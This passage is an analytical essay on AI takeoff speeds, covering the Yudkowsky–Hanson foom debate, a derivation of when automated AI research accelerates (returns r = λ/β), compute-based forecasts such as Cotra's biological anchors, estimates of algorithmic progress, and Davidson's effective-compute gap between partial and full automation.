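Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, surveyed models of this kind and found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. Predicting whether growth will explode therefore requires knowing whether returns increase. In the 2013 report where he asked each side to state its growth curves, Yudkowsky made this the central problem and called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

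Yudkowsky described a conversation in 2001 with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose chart showed Moore's Law continuing at its usual pace even after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why minds like that would not speed up the trend. Kurzweil seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as the abilities of the minds improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. He thought there was an underlying curve of difficulty, and that Moore's Law only recorded how fast human engineers had moved along it.

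The report also describes how self-improvement could fizzle. Suppose that w units of thinking produce log(w) units of improvement. A million units of thinking then yield about 13.8 units of improvement. Adding those 13.8 units to the original million raises the next yield by about 0.00001, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing.

Yudkowsky thought history contained both kinds of evidence. Exponentially more computing power had produced only linear gains in a given chess program's rating. Intel had also needed exponentially more research to improve its chips, but the chips' power had doubled more often than the research investment. He concluded that no single law of returns covered all cases, and that a good model would have to explain why the cases differed. The Intel comparison is a rough version of the one modellers now use to estimate *r*.

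He proposed to formalize each person's position separately, then combine the positions in a common model, and only then try to work out which growth curves were likely. He admitted that if a trustworthy-looking model predicted no foom, he probably couldn't help expecting to find a mistake in it.

Nick Bostrom offered a more compact formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

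Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to increase once AI reached human level, first because the AI would attract investment and later because it would do most of the work itself. He thought recalcitrance would probably fall. He therefore expected that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not rule out decades.

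The formula separates effort from recalcitrance, which people often confuse, but it is close to a definition. Anyone who observes an amount of effort and a rate of progress can call the ratio of effort to progress recalcitrance. To make a prediction, a modeller has to specify how recalcitrance changes as the system improves, which the formula doesn't do.

### The derivation

Economists had already proposed an answer for technology in general. In 1995 Charles Jones published an equation for the production of ideas, and he was trying to explain steady growth rather than explosions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the economics of recursive self-improvement began with a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which worked out when automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate or explode. Applied to AI software, Jones's equation is

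dA/dt = δ E^λ A^(1−β)

A is the quality of the software, measured by how efficiently it uses computing power. E is the research effort at a given moment, measured for example by the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive the researchers are.

The exponent λ measures how well research runs in parallel. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress 1.74 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

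(dA/dt)/A = δ E^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, the growth rate halves each time the software becomes four times as good. A fixed number of human researchers therefore can't sustain exponential progress. To keep the growth rate steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so effort must grow β/λ times as fast as the software.

The returns to software research are *r* = λ/β. When research effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort eventually grows at the same rate, and software quality doubles *r* times each time cumulative effort doubles. Researchers can estimate *r* without having observed an AI do research.

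Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort is proportional to software quality:

E = kA

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (kA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ k^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A again gives

(dA/dt)/A = δ k^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, which is the same as *r* being above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

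The threshold is at 1 because automation makes effort grow at the same rate as software. Keeping software's growth rate steady requires effort to grow β/λ times as fast as software. When β/λ is below 1, automation adds more effort than the rising difficulty requires, so research speeds up. Eth and Davidson therefore ask whether software has improved faster than the effort behind it has grown.

The earlier scenarios fit into the same equation. In Yudkowsky's 2008 version, doubling computing speed doubles research per year, so λ is 1, and ideas never get harder to find, so β is 0. The growth exponent, 1 + λ − β, is then 2. Kurzweil's reply amounts to the case where λ equals β.

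Bostrom's ratio also fits this equation. Optimization power becomes E^λ, and recalcitrance becomes A^(β−1)/δ, which falls as software improves whenever β is below 1. But falling recalcitrance does not guarantee that doublings of A get faster. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.9, effort rises as the software improves, and each unit of effort adds slightly more to A. Each doubling still takes about 7% longer than the one before, because β is greater than λ.

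### One case on each side of the threshold

Suppose AI has fully automated two fields of research. In both, λ is 0.8 and the first doubling of software quality takes twelve months. In the first field, ideas slowly get harder to find, with β at 0.5, so *r* is 1.6 and the growth exponent is 1.3. In the second, they get harder to find faster, with β at 1.1, so *r* is about 0.73 and the growth exponent is 0.7.

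Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. That factor is about 0.81 in the first field and 1.23 in the second.

| Doubling of software quality | Months needed when β = 0.5 | Months needed when β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 9.7 | 14.8 |
| 3rd | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| 4th | 6.4 | 22.4 |
| 10th | 1.8 | 78.0 |
| First ten together | 56 | 363 |

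Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. The first field gets there in under five years, and in the equation infinitely many more doublings follow within the next eight months. The second field needs about thirty years to complete ten doublings. "Fizzle" is slightly misleading because the field never stops improving, but automation has not produced an explosion there.

*r* determines whether research speeds up, but it does not alone determine the pace. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.25, *r* is still 1.6, but each doubling takes 90% as long as the last instead of 81%. A forecaster who wants a date also needs λ or β, and the length of the first doubling.

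The cases near the threshold weaken Yudkowsky's 2008 "soft-takeoff keyhole" argument. Growth in the equation is exactly exponential only when λ equals β, which is consistent with his argument, but it is nearly exponential when the two are close. If λ is 0.8, β is 0.78 and the first doubling takes twelve months, the first ten doublings take 113 months, compared with 120 at a constant pace. Hardly anyone would notice that acceleration over a thousandfold improvement. The keyhole is therefore a range of values, and its width depends on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

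### Good's "unquestionably" and the assumptions behind the threshold

The second field in the table is a counterexample to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In that field, machines design better machines at every step without human help, yet progress keeps slowing down because the feedback loop created by full automation is too weak. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point against Good and add that bottlenecks could also prevent an explosion.

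This also answers part of Hanson's objection, since the threshold defines when a feedback loop accelerates. It doesn't show that he was right about AI, because *r* could be on either side of 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort, so ideas do get harder to find. But the inventions in those industries did not do research themselves, and E = kA adds the assumption that AI does.

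The derivation uses a single variable, A, for both how good the AI software is and how many researchers it can supply. Ord points out that this models an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but never more intelligent. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

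Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about his own equation in 2008. He wrote that a model of faster minds leaves out the interesting part, because a chimpanzee can't do in a hundred years what a human does in ninety-five. Solomonoff also had second thoughts, arguing in a note added to his essay that a machine with *n* times the capacity would be much more than *n* times as productive, because its parts would share ideas far better than separate people can. In Jones's equation that would make λ greater than 1, whereas economists usually assume that it is at most 1. The equation lets researchers estimate how strongly self-improvement compounds, but it leaves out the qualitative differences between minds that Yudkowsky cared about most.

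The derivation also treats the exponents as constant, but in reality they could change. Software might improve easily for five doublings and then become much harder to improve, so research would speed up and later slow down. Cunningham and colleagues warn that acceleration at one moment does not imply acceleration forever. The infinity in the equation depends on constant exponents and, Ord argues, on the choice of a power law.

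Finally, E = kA assumes that only software limits research. If AI researchers also need experiments on scarce chips, or human help with some tasks, effort will grow more slowly than software. If a 1% improvement in software raises effective research effort by only 0.5%, for example, progress accelerates only when half of λ exceeds β. The field that exploded in the table has a λ of 0.8 and a β of 0.5. Half of λ is 0.4, so its progress would slow down instead, even though its *r* is still 1.6.

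## From counting insights to counting compute

The equation for self-improving software treats software quality as a single number that rises smoothly with research effort. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky instead argued over whether the discoveries researchers had yet to make were few and deep or many and small. By 2020, forecasters were asking how much computing power it would take to train a human-level system.

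### Progress that waits for ideas

In "The Weak Inside View", a post in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky recalls that he himself once used Moore's Law to estimate when computers would match the human brain, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did. He stopped when he realized that such estimates assume an AI that copies the brain's algorithms. Any other design would need a different amount of hardware, depending on how much its designers understood. By 2008 he considered Moore's Law a distraction in forecasting AI and called the whole approach "silly and a corruption of futurism".

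Moravec had predicted in 1988 how powerful the supercomputers of 2008 would be, and that they would equal a human brain. Yudkowsky agreed that the first prediction was more or less right, but he suspected that Moravec had overestimated how much computing power a human-level mind needs. He guessed that a skilled enough designer could fit a mind of roughly human ability on a desktop computer of 2008, or perhaps even of 1996. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so he thought evolution must have settled for very inefficient algorithms. He admitted that he had no real numbers behind the guess.

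He also thought that better hardware could not make up for a bad design. He wrote that he would not fear Cyc, a hand-built database of common sense, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. He thought chess programs such as Deep Blue gained little from extra computing power because they relied on brute-force search. Garry Kasparov relied instead on understanding the game's regularities, so he could keep improving at a steady rate with a steady amount of extra study.

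Hanson didn't think hardware was enough either, but he expected the missing ideas to be small. In "Friendly Teams" he wrote that most tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate among a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart's team would have done much better if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to see modern software. After the 2011 debate Hanson gave hardware a larger role. He wrote that AI succeeds when computers become cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously", and that new architectures deserved little of the credit.

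Nobody has found a way to count insights, even in hindsight. Readers of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective that scores both men's predictions, tried to count those behind GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. One cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had described its advance over GPT-3 as a hundred little improvements. Another expected that within a few years somebody would match GPT-4 with very simple code and at most two new ideas. Each found support for a different side of the 2008 argument.

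### Deep learning and scaling laws

Compute is much easier to count than insights, and it turned out to matter far more than Yudkowsky had expected. The retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* dates the change to 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet beat its rivals. Neural networks were an old method, but AlexNet's creators ran theirs on graphics processors, which let them train a much larger network than usual in about a week. Over the next eight years, the compute developers used for training doubled roughly every six months. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that this would have greatly surprised anyone who had believed Yudkowsky and surprised a follower of Hanson much less.

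Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning scaled and generalized faster than the view he had argued to Hanson implied. But he attributes the dependence on compute to researchers' limited abilities, not to anything fundamental about computer science. He may be right, but nobody can test this without building a human-level AI on an old desktop computer. Until then, the claim is consistent with any amount of spending on chips.

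In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which made the importance of compute precise. They trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When they increased the model's size, its data and its compute together, loss fell along a power law:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here C is the training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as the depth and width of the network hardly mattered within wide limits.

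Researchers could now use the scaling law to predict the loss of a larger version of an existing system before anyone built it. The law doesn't predict abilities, however. A model with 11% less loss might write much better computer programs or only slightly better ones.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy used this approach to forecast when AI would be able to transform the economy. Davidson built on the report in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, where he summarizes its core as three factors: the compute needed to train such an AI with 2020 algorithms, how quickly new ideas lower that requirement, and the growth of the largest training runs as chips get cheaper and budgets increase. The forecast date is when the largest affordable run meets the falling requirement.

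The training requirement is the hardest of these to estimate, and this is where biology comes in. Cotra started from an estimate by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. She then considered several "anchors" for how much computation it might take to train a comparable machine:

- **Lifetime:** a person reaches the age of about thirty after 10^9 seconds, so learning as efficiently as a human brain would take about 10^24 operations.
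- **Evolution:** repeating the work of all the nervous systems in our ancestry would take about 10^41 operations.
- **Neural networks:** a network that does roughly as much computation per second as the brain needs an amount of training that scaling trends can suggest. The answer depends on whether it gets feedback on its actions after seconds or after months, so Cotra used three versions.
- **Genome:** a variant in which the network has about as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

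The lifetime and evolution figures differ by a factor of 10^17, so the result depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets. Cotra gave the three neural-network versions a combined weight of 65%. She reserved 10% for the possibility that no amount of compute she considered would be enough with 2020 methods. She assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute requirement every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years. Her median date was around 2052, but she moved it to 2040 in 2022.

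Six years later, Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calls her report the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s and credits it with getting the importance of scaling right. But the rate of algorithmic progress it assumed now looks much too slow. If better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two and a half years, it falls by a factor of 16 in ten years, compared with about 59,000 if they cut it to a third every year, a common estimate for language models.

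Forecasts of this type have since moved to earlier dates. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues put the central estimates of compute-based models in the 2030s. Language models drafted the report under human direction. Sarma and colleagues regard trends in compute as a real signal because they follow from hardware economics, but warn that influential models of this kind have had too little independent testing.

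### An insight as a multiplier

In terms of effective compute, a training method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the computation is equivalent to ten times as many chips. This largely removes the old disagreement about the size of insights, because three ideas that each double efficiency have the same effect as one that multiplies it by eight. Hanson's thousands of small insights and Yudkowsky's handful of deep ones can add up to the same total, and a forecaster who needs only the total doesn't have to decide how to divide it into insights. But small gains would arrive steadily, while a single deep idea might supply a decade's worth of gains in a month.

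Translating insights into compute also assumes that an older method could have reached the same result with more chips. But some older methods stop improving before they reach the level of the new one. More compute can't make up the difference, so the new idea has no compute multiplier. Yudkowsky gives Cyc as an example of a method that would fall short even on a Moon-sized computer.

Cotra allows for this possibility with her 10% probability that these methods won't work, but her model doesn't include a probability for when better ones will arrive. If the compute requirement is infinite, halving it every few years leaves it infinite, so those cases add nothing to the probability of advanced AI in any year. Yudkowsky would expect some of them to end abruptly, when a discovery makes a previously impossible training run cheap.

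### Yudkowsky against the anchors

In 2021 Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written partly as imaginary dialogues. A fictional Moravec insists that he has carefully examined a graph of computing power and found it surprisingly regular. Yudkowsky disputed the step from the brain's computation to the amount an AI would need, but not the graph itself.

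He illustrated this with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but that figure can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because brains and computers use power differently. He thought the same held for computation, since evolution and gradient descent (the gradual adjustment that trains a neural network) search for solutions differently. He also objected to representing future discoveries as a steady halving of the compute required, because he expected human-level AI to come from methods that researchers in 2020 did not have.

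Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that the anchors were more useful for setting rough bounds than for naming a year. If existing methods would work with enough compute, advanced AI is unlikely to arrive much later than when that compute becomes affordable, and a new insight could only bring it forward. This answers the comparison with electricity well, because more training compute had been improving models for years, whereas supplying a computer with more power doesn't make it more intelligent. It doesn't answer people who think existing methods would never work.

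Some readers took positions between the two. One commenter thought that Yudkowsky had caricatured Moravec and considered hardware very important, but still agreed that Cotra had spread her probability over several anchors with little basis in engineering.

Yudkowsky expected the first transformative AI to come from finding out how to make something work at all, rather than from giving GPT-3 more parameters. He argued this to Paul Christiano in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten summarizes as an argument about "the secret sauce". His examples were the Wright brothers, who worked out how to fly rather than giving a failed aeroplane four times the wingspan, and the Hiroshima bomb, which came from working out how to make a new kind of bomb rather than enlarging an ordinary one.

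Christiano answered that whoever can build an impressive thing can usually build a slightly less impressive version a little earlier. He accepted that the step from chimpanzees to humans looks like an exception, but he argued that natural selection had not selected chimpanzees for technological ability, so a few simple changes could produce a large jump. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, somebody will probably have made it already. Yudkowsky agreed that deliberate optimization for general ability should change the curve somewhat, but he saw no reason why it should guarantee a smooth one.

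### AlphaGo Zero as a test case

Hanson and Yudkowsky had returned to the question in October 2017, after DeepMind announced the self-taught Go program AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had trained on games between strong human players. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, and within three days it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It was also simpler, with one neural network instead of two.

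Yudkowsky thought this counted against Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content, because a simple architecture had done better without any of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over thousands of years. He added that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress, because reality had turned out more extreme than his own position in the debate.

Hanson did not think one game was much evidence about general AI. Computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero added a powerful one. He wanted to know how many such tools a system would need to do everything people do, and success at a game with fixed rules and an exact score doesn't show that the number is small.

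AlphaGo Zero needed only four of Google's specialized AI chips to play a game, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation that thinking would take little computation once someone had the right algorithm. But in *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that training it used about 300,000 times as much computation as training AlexNet. The program had a simple design and used no human knowledge, but it needed an enormous amount of trial and error to discover its own. Neither Yudkowsky's nor Hanson's 2008 position had combined these features.

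### Byrnes's case for a new paradigm

In *Foom & Doom* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes revived the idea of a small project with a decisive insight. He believes that large language models, which learn mainly by imitating human text, will not reach superintelligence. He expects it to come from a still undiscovered kind of AI that learns more like the human brain. He cites the cortex as evidence that such a method exists, because the same basic learning machinery lets people master language, mathematics and engineering, most of which evolution never prepared them for.

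On this view, the compute in today's data centres is the wrong thing to measure. Byrnes expects a human-level AI of the new kind to need something like one gaming graphics card, even for training, which is close to Yudkowsky's guess about desktop computers. Byrnes also thinks that getting from the first version that looks at all impressive to superintelligence would take very little research, perhaps between zero and thirty person-years. Takeoff could then be very fast even before the AI had done any research on itself. In 2008 the argument for a fast foom depended mostly on recursive self-improvement, so this is a separate argument for the same conclusion.

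Byrnes considers three objections. If such a powerful method existed, someone might already have found it, but he points out that AI researchers keep finding important methods that earlier researchers missed. Language models might also become superintelligent first, making the new paradigm too late to matter, or they might discover it themselves, making it one more product of automated research. He doubts that they will be capable of either.

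He also answers Christiano's point about inferior early versions. Imitating people makes a language model useful long before it can work things out for itself, so the public gets years of gradually improving products. A system that had to learn everything from scratch might look like a toy until it was close to human level. Few people would pay attention to its early versions, and the whole sequence might be short.

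His argument is coherent, and a compute-based model cannot refute it because such a model starts from methods people already know. But the argument depends on a strong claim about the limits of language models. Each kind of work they learn to do without a new paradigm makes that claim less likely, and makes it more likely that language models, rather than a small human team, would discover the next method.

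### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, provides the evidence that better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. The team began with an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed important innovations of that period from small models, one at a time, and measured how much efficiency was lost. Together these innovations accounted for less than a factor of ten. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of ten, which left most of the 22,000 unexplained.

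Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain by training models at a range of sizes. They compared the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage grew with scale. Many other innovations gave about the same benefit at every scale. By extrapolating their results and adding estimates from other work, the team could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the change from LSTMs to transformers.

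A simplified example shows why this is a problem for a single multiplier. Let C be compute, measured as a multiple of the amount at which two methods perform equally well, and suppose that the old method needs C^1.2 to match what the new one achieves with C. The new method's multiplier is then C^0.2, which is about 4 when C is a thousand and about 63 when C is a billion. The value of the same idea therefore depends on how many chips the laboratory has.

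In the discussion of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a reader argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer than from a shipment of modern chips, because they would have made good progress on the hardware they had and bought more once they knew what to run on it. The results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the transformer would have helped much less on 2008 computers than it does today, and that the researchers would have had to buy the extra hardware before they saw most of the benefit.

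The evidence doesn't clearly favour either side of the 2008 argument. One architectural change produced most of the measured gain, much as Yudkowsky expected of deep insights. But it did so only because developers were also increasing compute very quickly, and Hanson better anticipated how much that growth would matter. If insights and compute multiply each other's value, progress can't in general be divided between them. The same interaction can bias estimates of *r* that use data from years when compute was growing.

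For small models, algorithms have improved much more slowly than the headline figures suggest. A 22,000-fold gain over eleven years averages about 2.5-fold a year. Excluding the effects of scale, Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of less than 100-fold over the same period, which averages at most about 1.5-fold a year.

### How fast algorithms improve

Published estimates of how much algorithmic efficiency improves each year range from a factor of less than 2 to a factor of 60. In his post on takeoff speeds, Davidson cites two estimates for image recognition. OpenAI found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, a factor of about 1.7 a year, and a later analysis by the research institute Epoch AI found a doubling every 10 months, a factor of 2.3 a year. Davidson suspected that language models were improving faster.

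The usual estimate that language model algorithms become about 3 times more efficient each year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Anson Ho and colleagues examined how well models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of accuracy halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to the total improvement than better algorithms did. Their measure leaves out anything that makes a model more useful without making it better at predicting text, such as training it to follow instructions.

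*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and another group of colleagues, used benchmark scores instead. It combined them using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of about 6 each year. A higher figure is not surprising, because benchmark scores reflect better data and extra training after the main run as well as better prediction. But developers also prepare their models for the kinds of questions in benchmarks, which can raise scores more than it raises general ability.

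Aaron Scher's estimate of 16 to 60 times a year comes from a post he called a quick analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025). He measured how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after a model first reaches it. Later developers have an easier task than the first because they know the result is possible, and they can train a small model on a large one's answers without counting the compute used to train the large one.

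These differences are large enough to matter in a forecast. For each rate, the last column below shows how long better algorithms alone would take to raise effective compute a thousandfold.

| Estimate | What stays fixed while compute falls | Gain per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Accuracy at predicting text | About 3 times | 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Score on combined benchmarks | About 6 times | 3.9 |
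| Scher, 2025 | A capability that an earlier model has already reached | 16 to 60 times | 2.5 to 1.7 |

To model takeoff, a modeller needs the rate at which better software extends what the most advanced systems can do. Scher's figure is more useful for estimating how soon other developers could reproduce an advance, so a modeller who used it for the leading project would overestimate the speed of takeoff. The two lower figures come closer to measuring that rate, but both are from years in which developers kept adding chips.

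## The effective-compute gap between partial and full automation

Better algorithms and more chips determine how fast effective compute grows. The length of a takeoff also depends on how much effective compute must grow between AI that can do some work and AI that can do all of it. People first discussed this gap in terms of how far an ordinary mind is from an exceptional one.

In the essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky wrote that people deal socially only with other people, so they imagine a scale of intelligence running from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He drew his own scale with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end, and the line continuing far to the right. Bostrom later made the same comparison in *Superintelligence*.

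This picture underlies his 2008 claim that an AI at the level of an ordinary person would be close to surpassing everyone. The claim also assumes that if the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is tiny, crossing it takes little work.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* disputes this picture. It cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, who found that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the worst. In one round of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100. These people were all good enough to enter their field, so the gap between an average person and the best is probably larger still. But nobody knows how much of that gap comes from general intelligence rather than training or motivation.

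AI Impacts also estimated how long machines took to cross the human range at particular tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* starts the period with a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956 and ends it with Chinook, which became champion in 1994. AI Impacts published similar estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), and has others for chess and for ImageNet, a test of image recognition.

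| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

These dates are rough. Chinook won its title after six draws, when the world champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness, and it never beat him. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* tried to measure how long machines took to go from the worst human performance to average and then superhuman performance, but moved to a different question, partly because developers test some programs only against experts. AI Impacts also acknowledges that board games are overrepresented.

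The number of years that progress takes doesn't measure difficulty directly, because it also depends on how quickly programmers get better computers. If the computing power available to Go programs doubled every eighteen months, it grew about a millionfold in thirty years. Today's developers increase the computing power of their training runs much faster than that, so they could achieve the same millionfold growth in less time.

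People who believe the human range is narrow sometimes point to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed the best humans at chess and Go after hours of playing against itself. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* does not treat this as confirmation, because the first programs to play these games at a weak human level appeared decades earlier. It allows that AlphaZero might be a better guide to how more general systems will cross the range.

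The similarity of human brains doesn't settle how large the gap is either. AI Impacts explains that harmful mutations appear in every generation, so people would differ in ability even if improving on the best human brain were extremely hard. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't show that adding a part would improve it.

### From a scale of minds to a ratio of compute

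Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, replaced the scale of minds with a scale of training compute. He asked how much effective compute it would take to train AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, and how much to train AI that can readily do all of them. The effective-compute gap is the second amount divided by the first:

gap = (effective compute for 100% of tasks) / (effective compute for 20% of tasks)

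Each task is weighted by its share of people's total earnings in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if organizations could profitably adapt their work to use AI for it within a year of making this a priority. Davidson called 20% a fairly arbitrary choice. A single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

If we measure the gap in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), the length of takeoff is roughly

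years = (orders of magnitude in the gap) / (orders of magnitude gained per year)

Suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, and effective compute grows tenfold each year. Takeoff then lasts four years. If help from AI doubles the average growth rate to two orders of magnitude a year, or a hundredfold, takeoff lasts two years.

A narrow human range corresponds to a small gap. If a tenfold increase in effective compute were enough to get from 20% to 100% automation, takeoff in the same example would last one year, or six months with help from AI.

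### The evidence for a gap of 10,000

Davidson's best guess for the gap was four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. His full study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, considers eight kinds of evidence and gives each a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Suggested gap, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | At most 12, using his median | 5 |
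| Limits of existing AI | Lowers the maximum to about 9 | 3 |
| Differences between domains | About 5; more than 3, and 8 is plausible | 4 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise, with no figure | 4 |
| Progress within one domain | About 5; more than 4 | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3; 0.5 is plausible | 3 |
| Animal brain size | About 3; 1 is plausible | 2 |
| Delay before feedback in training | More than 5 | 2 |

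Davidson's median estimate was that full automation would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24, so existing AI was between eleven and twelve orders of magnitude short of full automation. (The summary of his study gives 7.5, which appears to be a slip.) He also thought that a system trained with 300 times as much effective compute as that run would still fall short of 20% automation, so the gap between 20% and full automation is at most about nine orders of magnitude.

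Some tasks are much easier for AI than others. The researcher Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated how larger successors to GPT-3 would perform on a set of benchmarks, and projected that they would need four or five orders of magnitude less training compute to score 90% on the easiest than on the hardest. Davidson reduced this gap to three orders of magnitude, partly to allow for more efficient training methods, then added two because paid work is more varied than test questions.

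He also compared AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, with OpenAI's first GPT model. The two networks had similar numbers of parameters, but AlphaStar took about 20,000 times as much compute to train. If some jobs need training like AlphaStar's and others need only training like GPT's, the gap could be very wide.

Davidson estimated the gap from progress within one domain, language. GPT-3 used roughly 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2. Based on experience with both models, he guessed that going from automating 20% of language tasks to automating all of them would take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. He lowered this to about four to allow for better training methods.

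The evidence from Go suggests a much smaller gap. An intermediate amateur is about 2,800 Elo points below the world's best player. Each doubling of training compute raised AlphaGo's rating by 300 to 700 points, so four to nine doublings would cover the difference. That is one to three orders of magnitude, compared with the six that thirty years of steady hardware growth would imply. Older Go programs used different methods, so the apparent width of the human range, measured in compute, depends on the method used.

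The evidence closest to Yudkowsky's argument comes from human brain size. Among humans, a 10% larger brain is associated with about 4.5 more IQ points. At that rate, a tenfold increase, which is equivalent to 24 successive increases of 10%, would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If a model ten times larger needs 100 times as much training compute, the gap is two orders of magnitude. Nobody has a brain ten times the size of another person's, and Davidson called the extrapolation heroic.

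The animal comparisons are also imprecise. Human brains have three times the capacity of chimpanzee brains, which suggests a gap of one or two orders of magnitude after allowing for better "software". But if rats could be bred to do 20% of human tasks, the gap would be four to six orders of magnitude.

Automating only part of a job can be hard. An AI that writes good presentations from a carefully formatted plan is not much use if somebody must still spend hours preparing the plan. Companies may therefore automate little until AI can do nearly the whole job. In that case, 20% automation would come only shortly before 100%.

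If AI could learn 20% of tasks from feedback that arrives after ten seconds but had to wait a month for feedback on the rest, learning the rest would take about five orders of magnitude more training compute. Davidson gave this little weight because he wasn't sure that feedback delay was a useful concept.

Davidson's estimate of four orders of magnitude is a judgement, since no calculation combines the eight rows into a single figure. It also depends on how difficult full automation is. He would expect a gap of two or three orders of magnitude if full automation took only 10^30 operations with 2020 algorithms, and five or six if it took 10^38 or more.

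The evidence from Go and human brains fits Yudkowsky's view fairly well. The wider estimates come mostly from differences between tasks. Suppose that AI always goes from beginner to expert with a tenfold increase in effective compute, but needs four orders of magnitude more to become a beginner at the hardest task than at the easiest. Going from beginner at the easiest task to expert at the hardest then takes five orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky could therefore be right that the human range is narrow at each task and still be wrong about how long takeoff lasts.

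### Running the model

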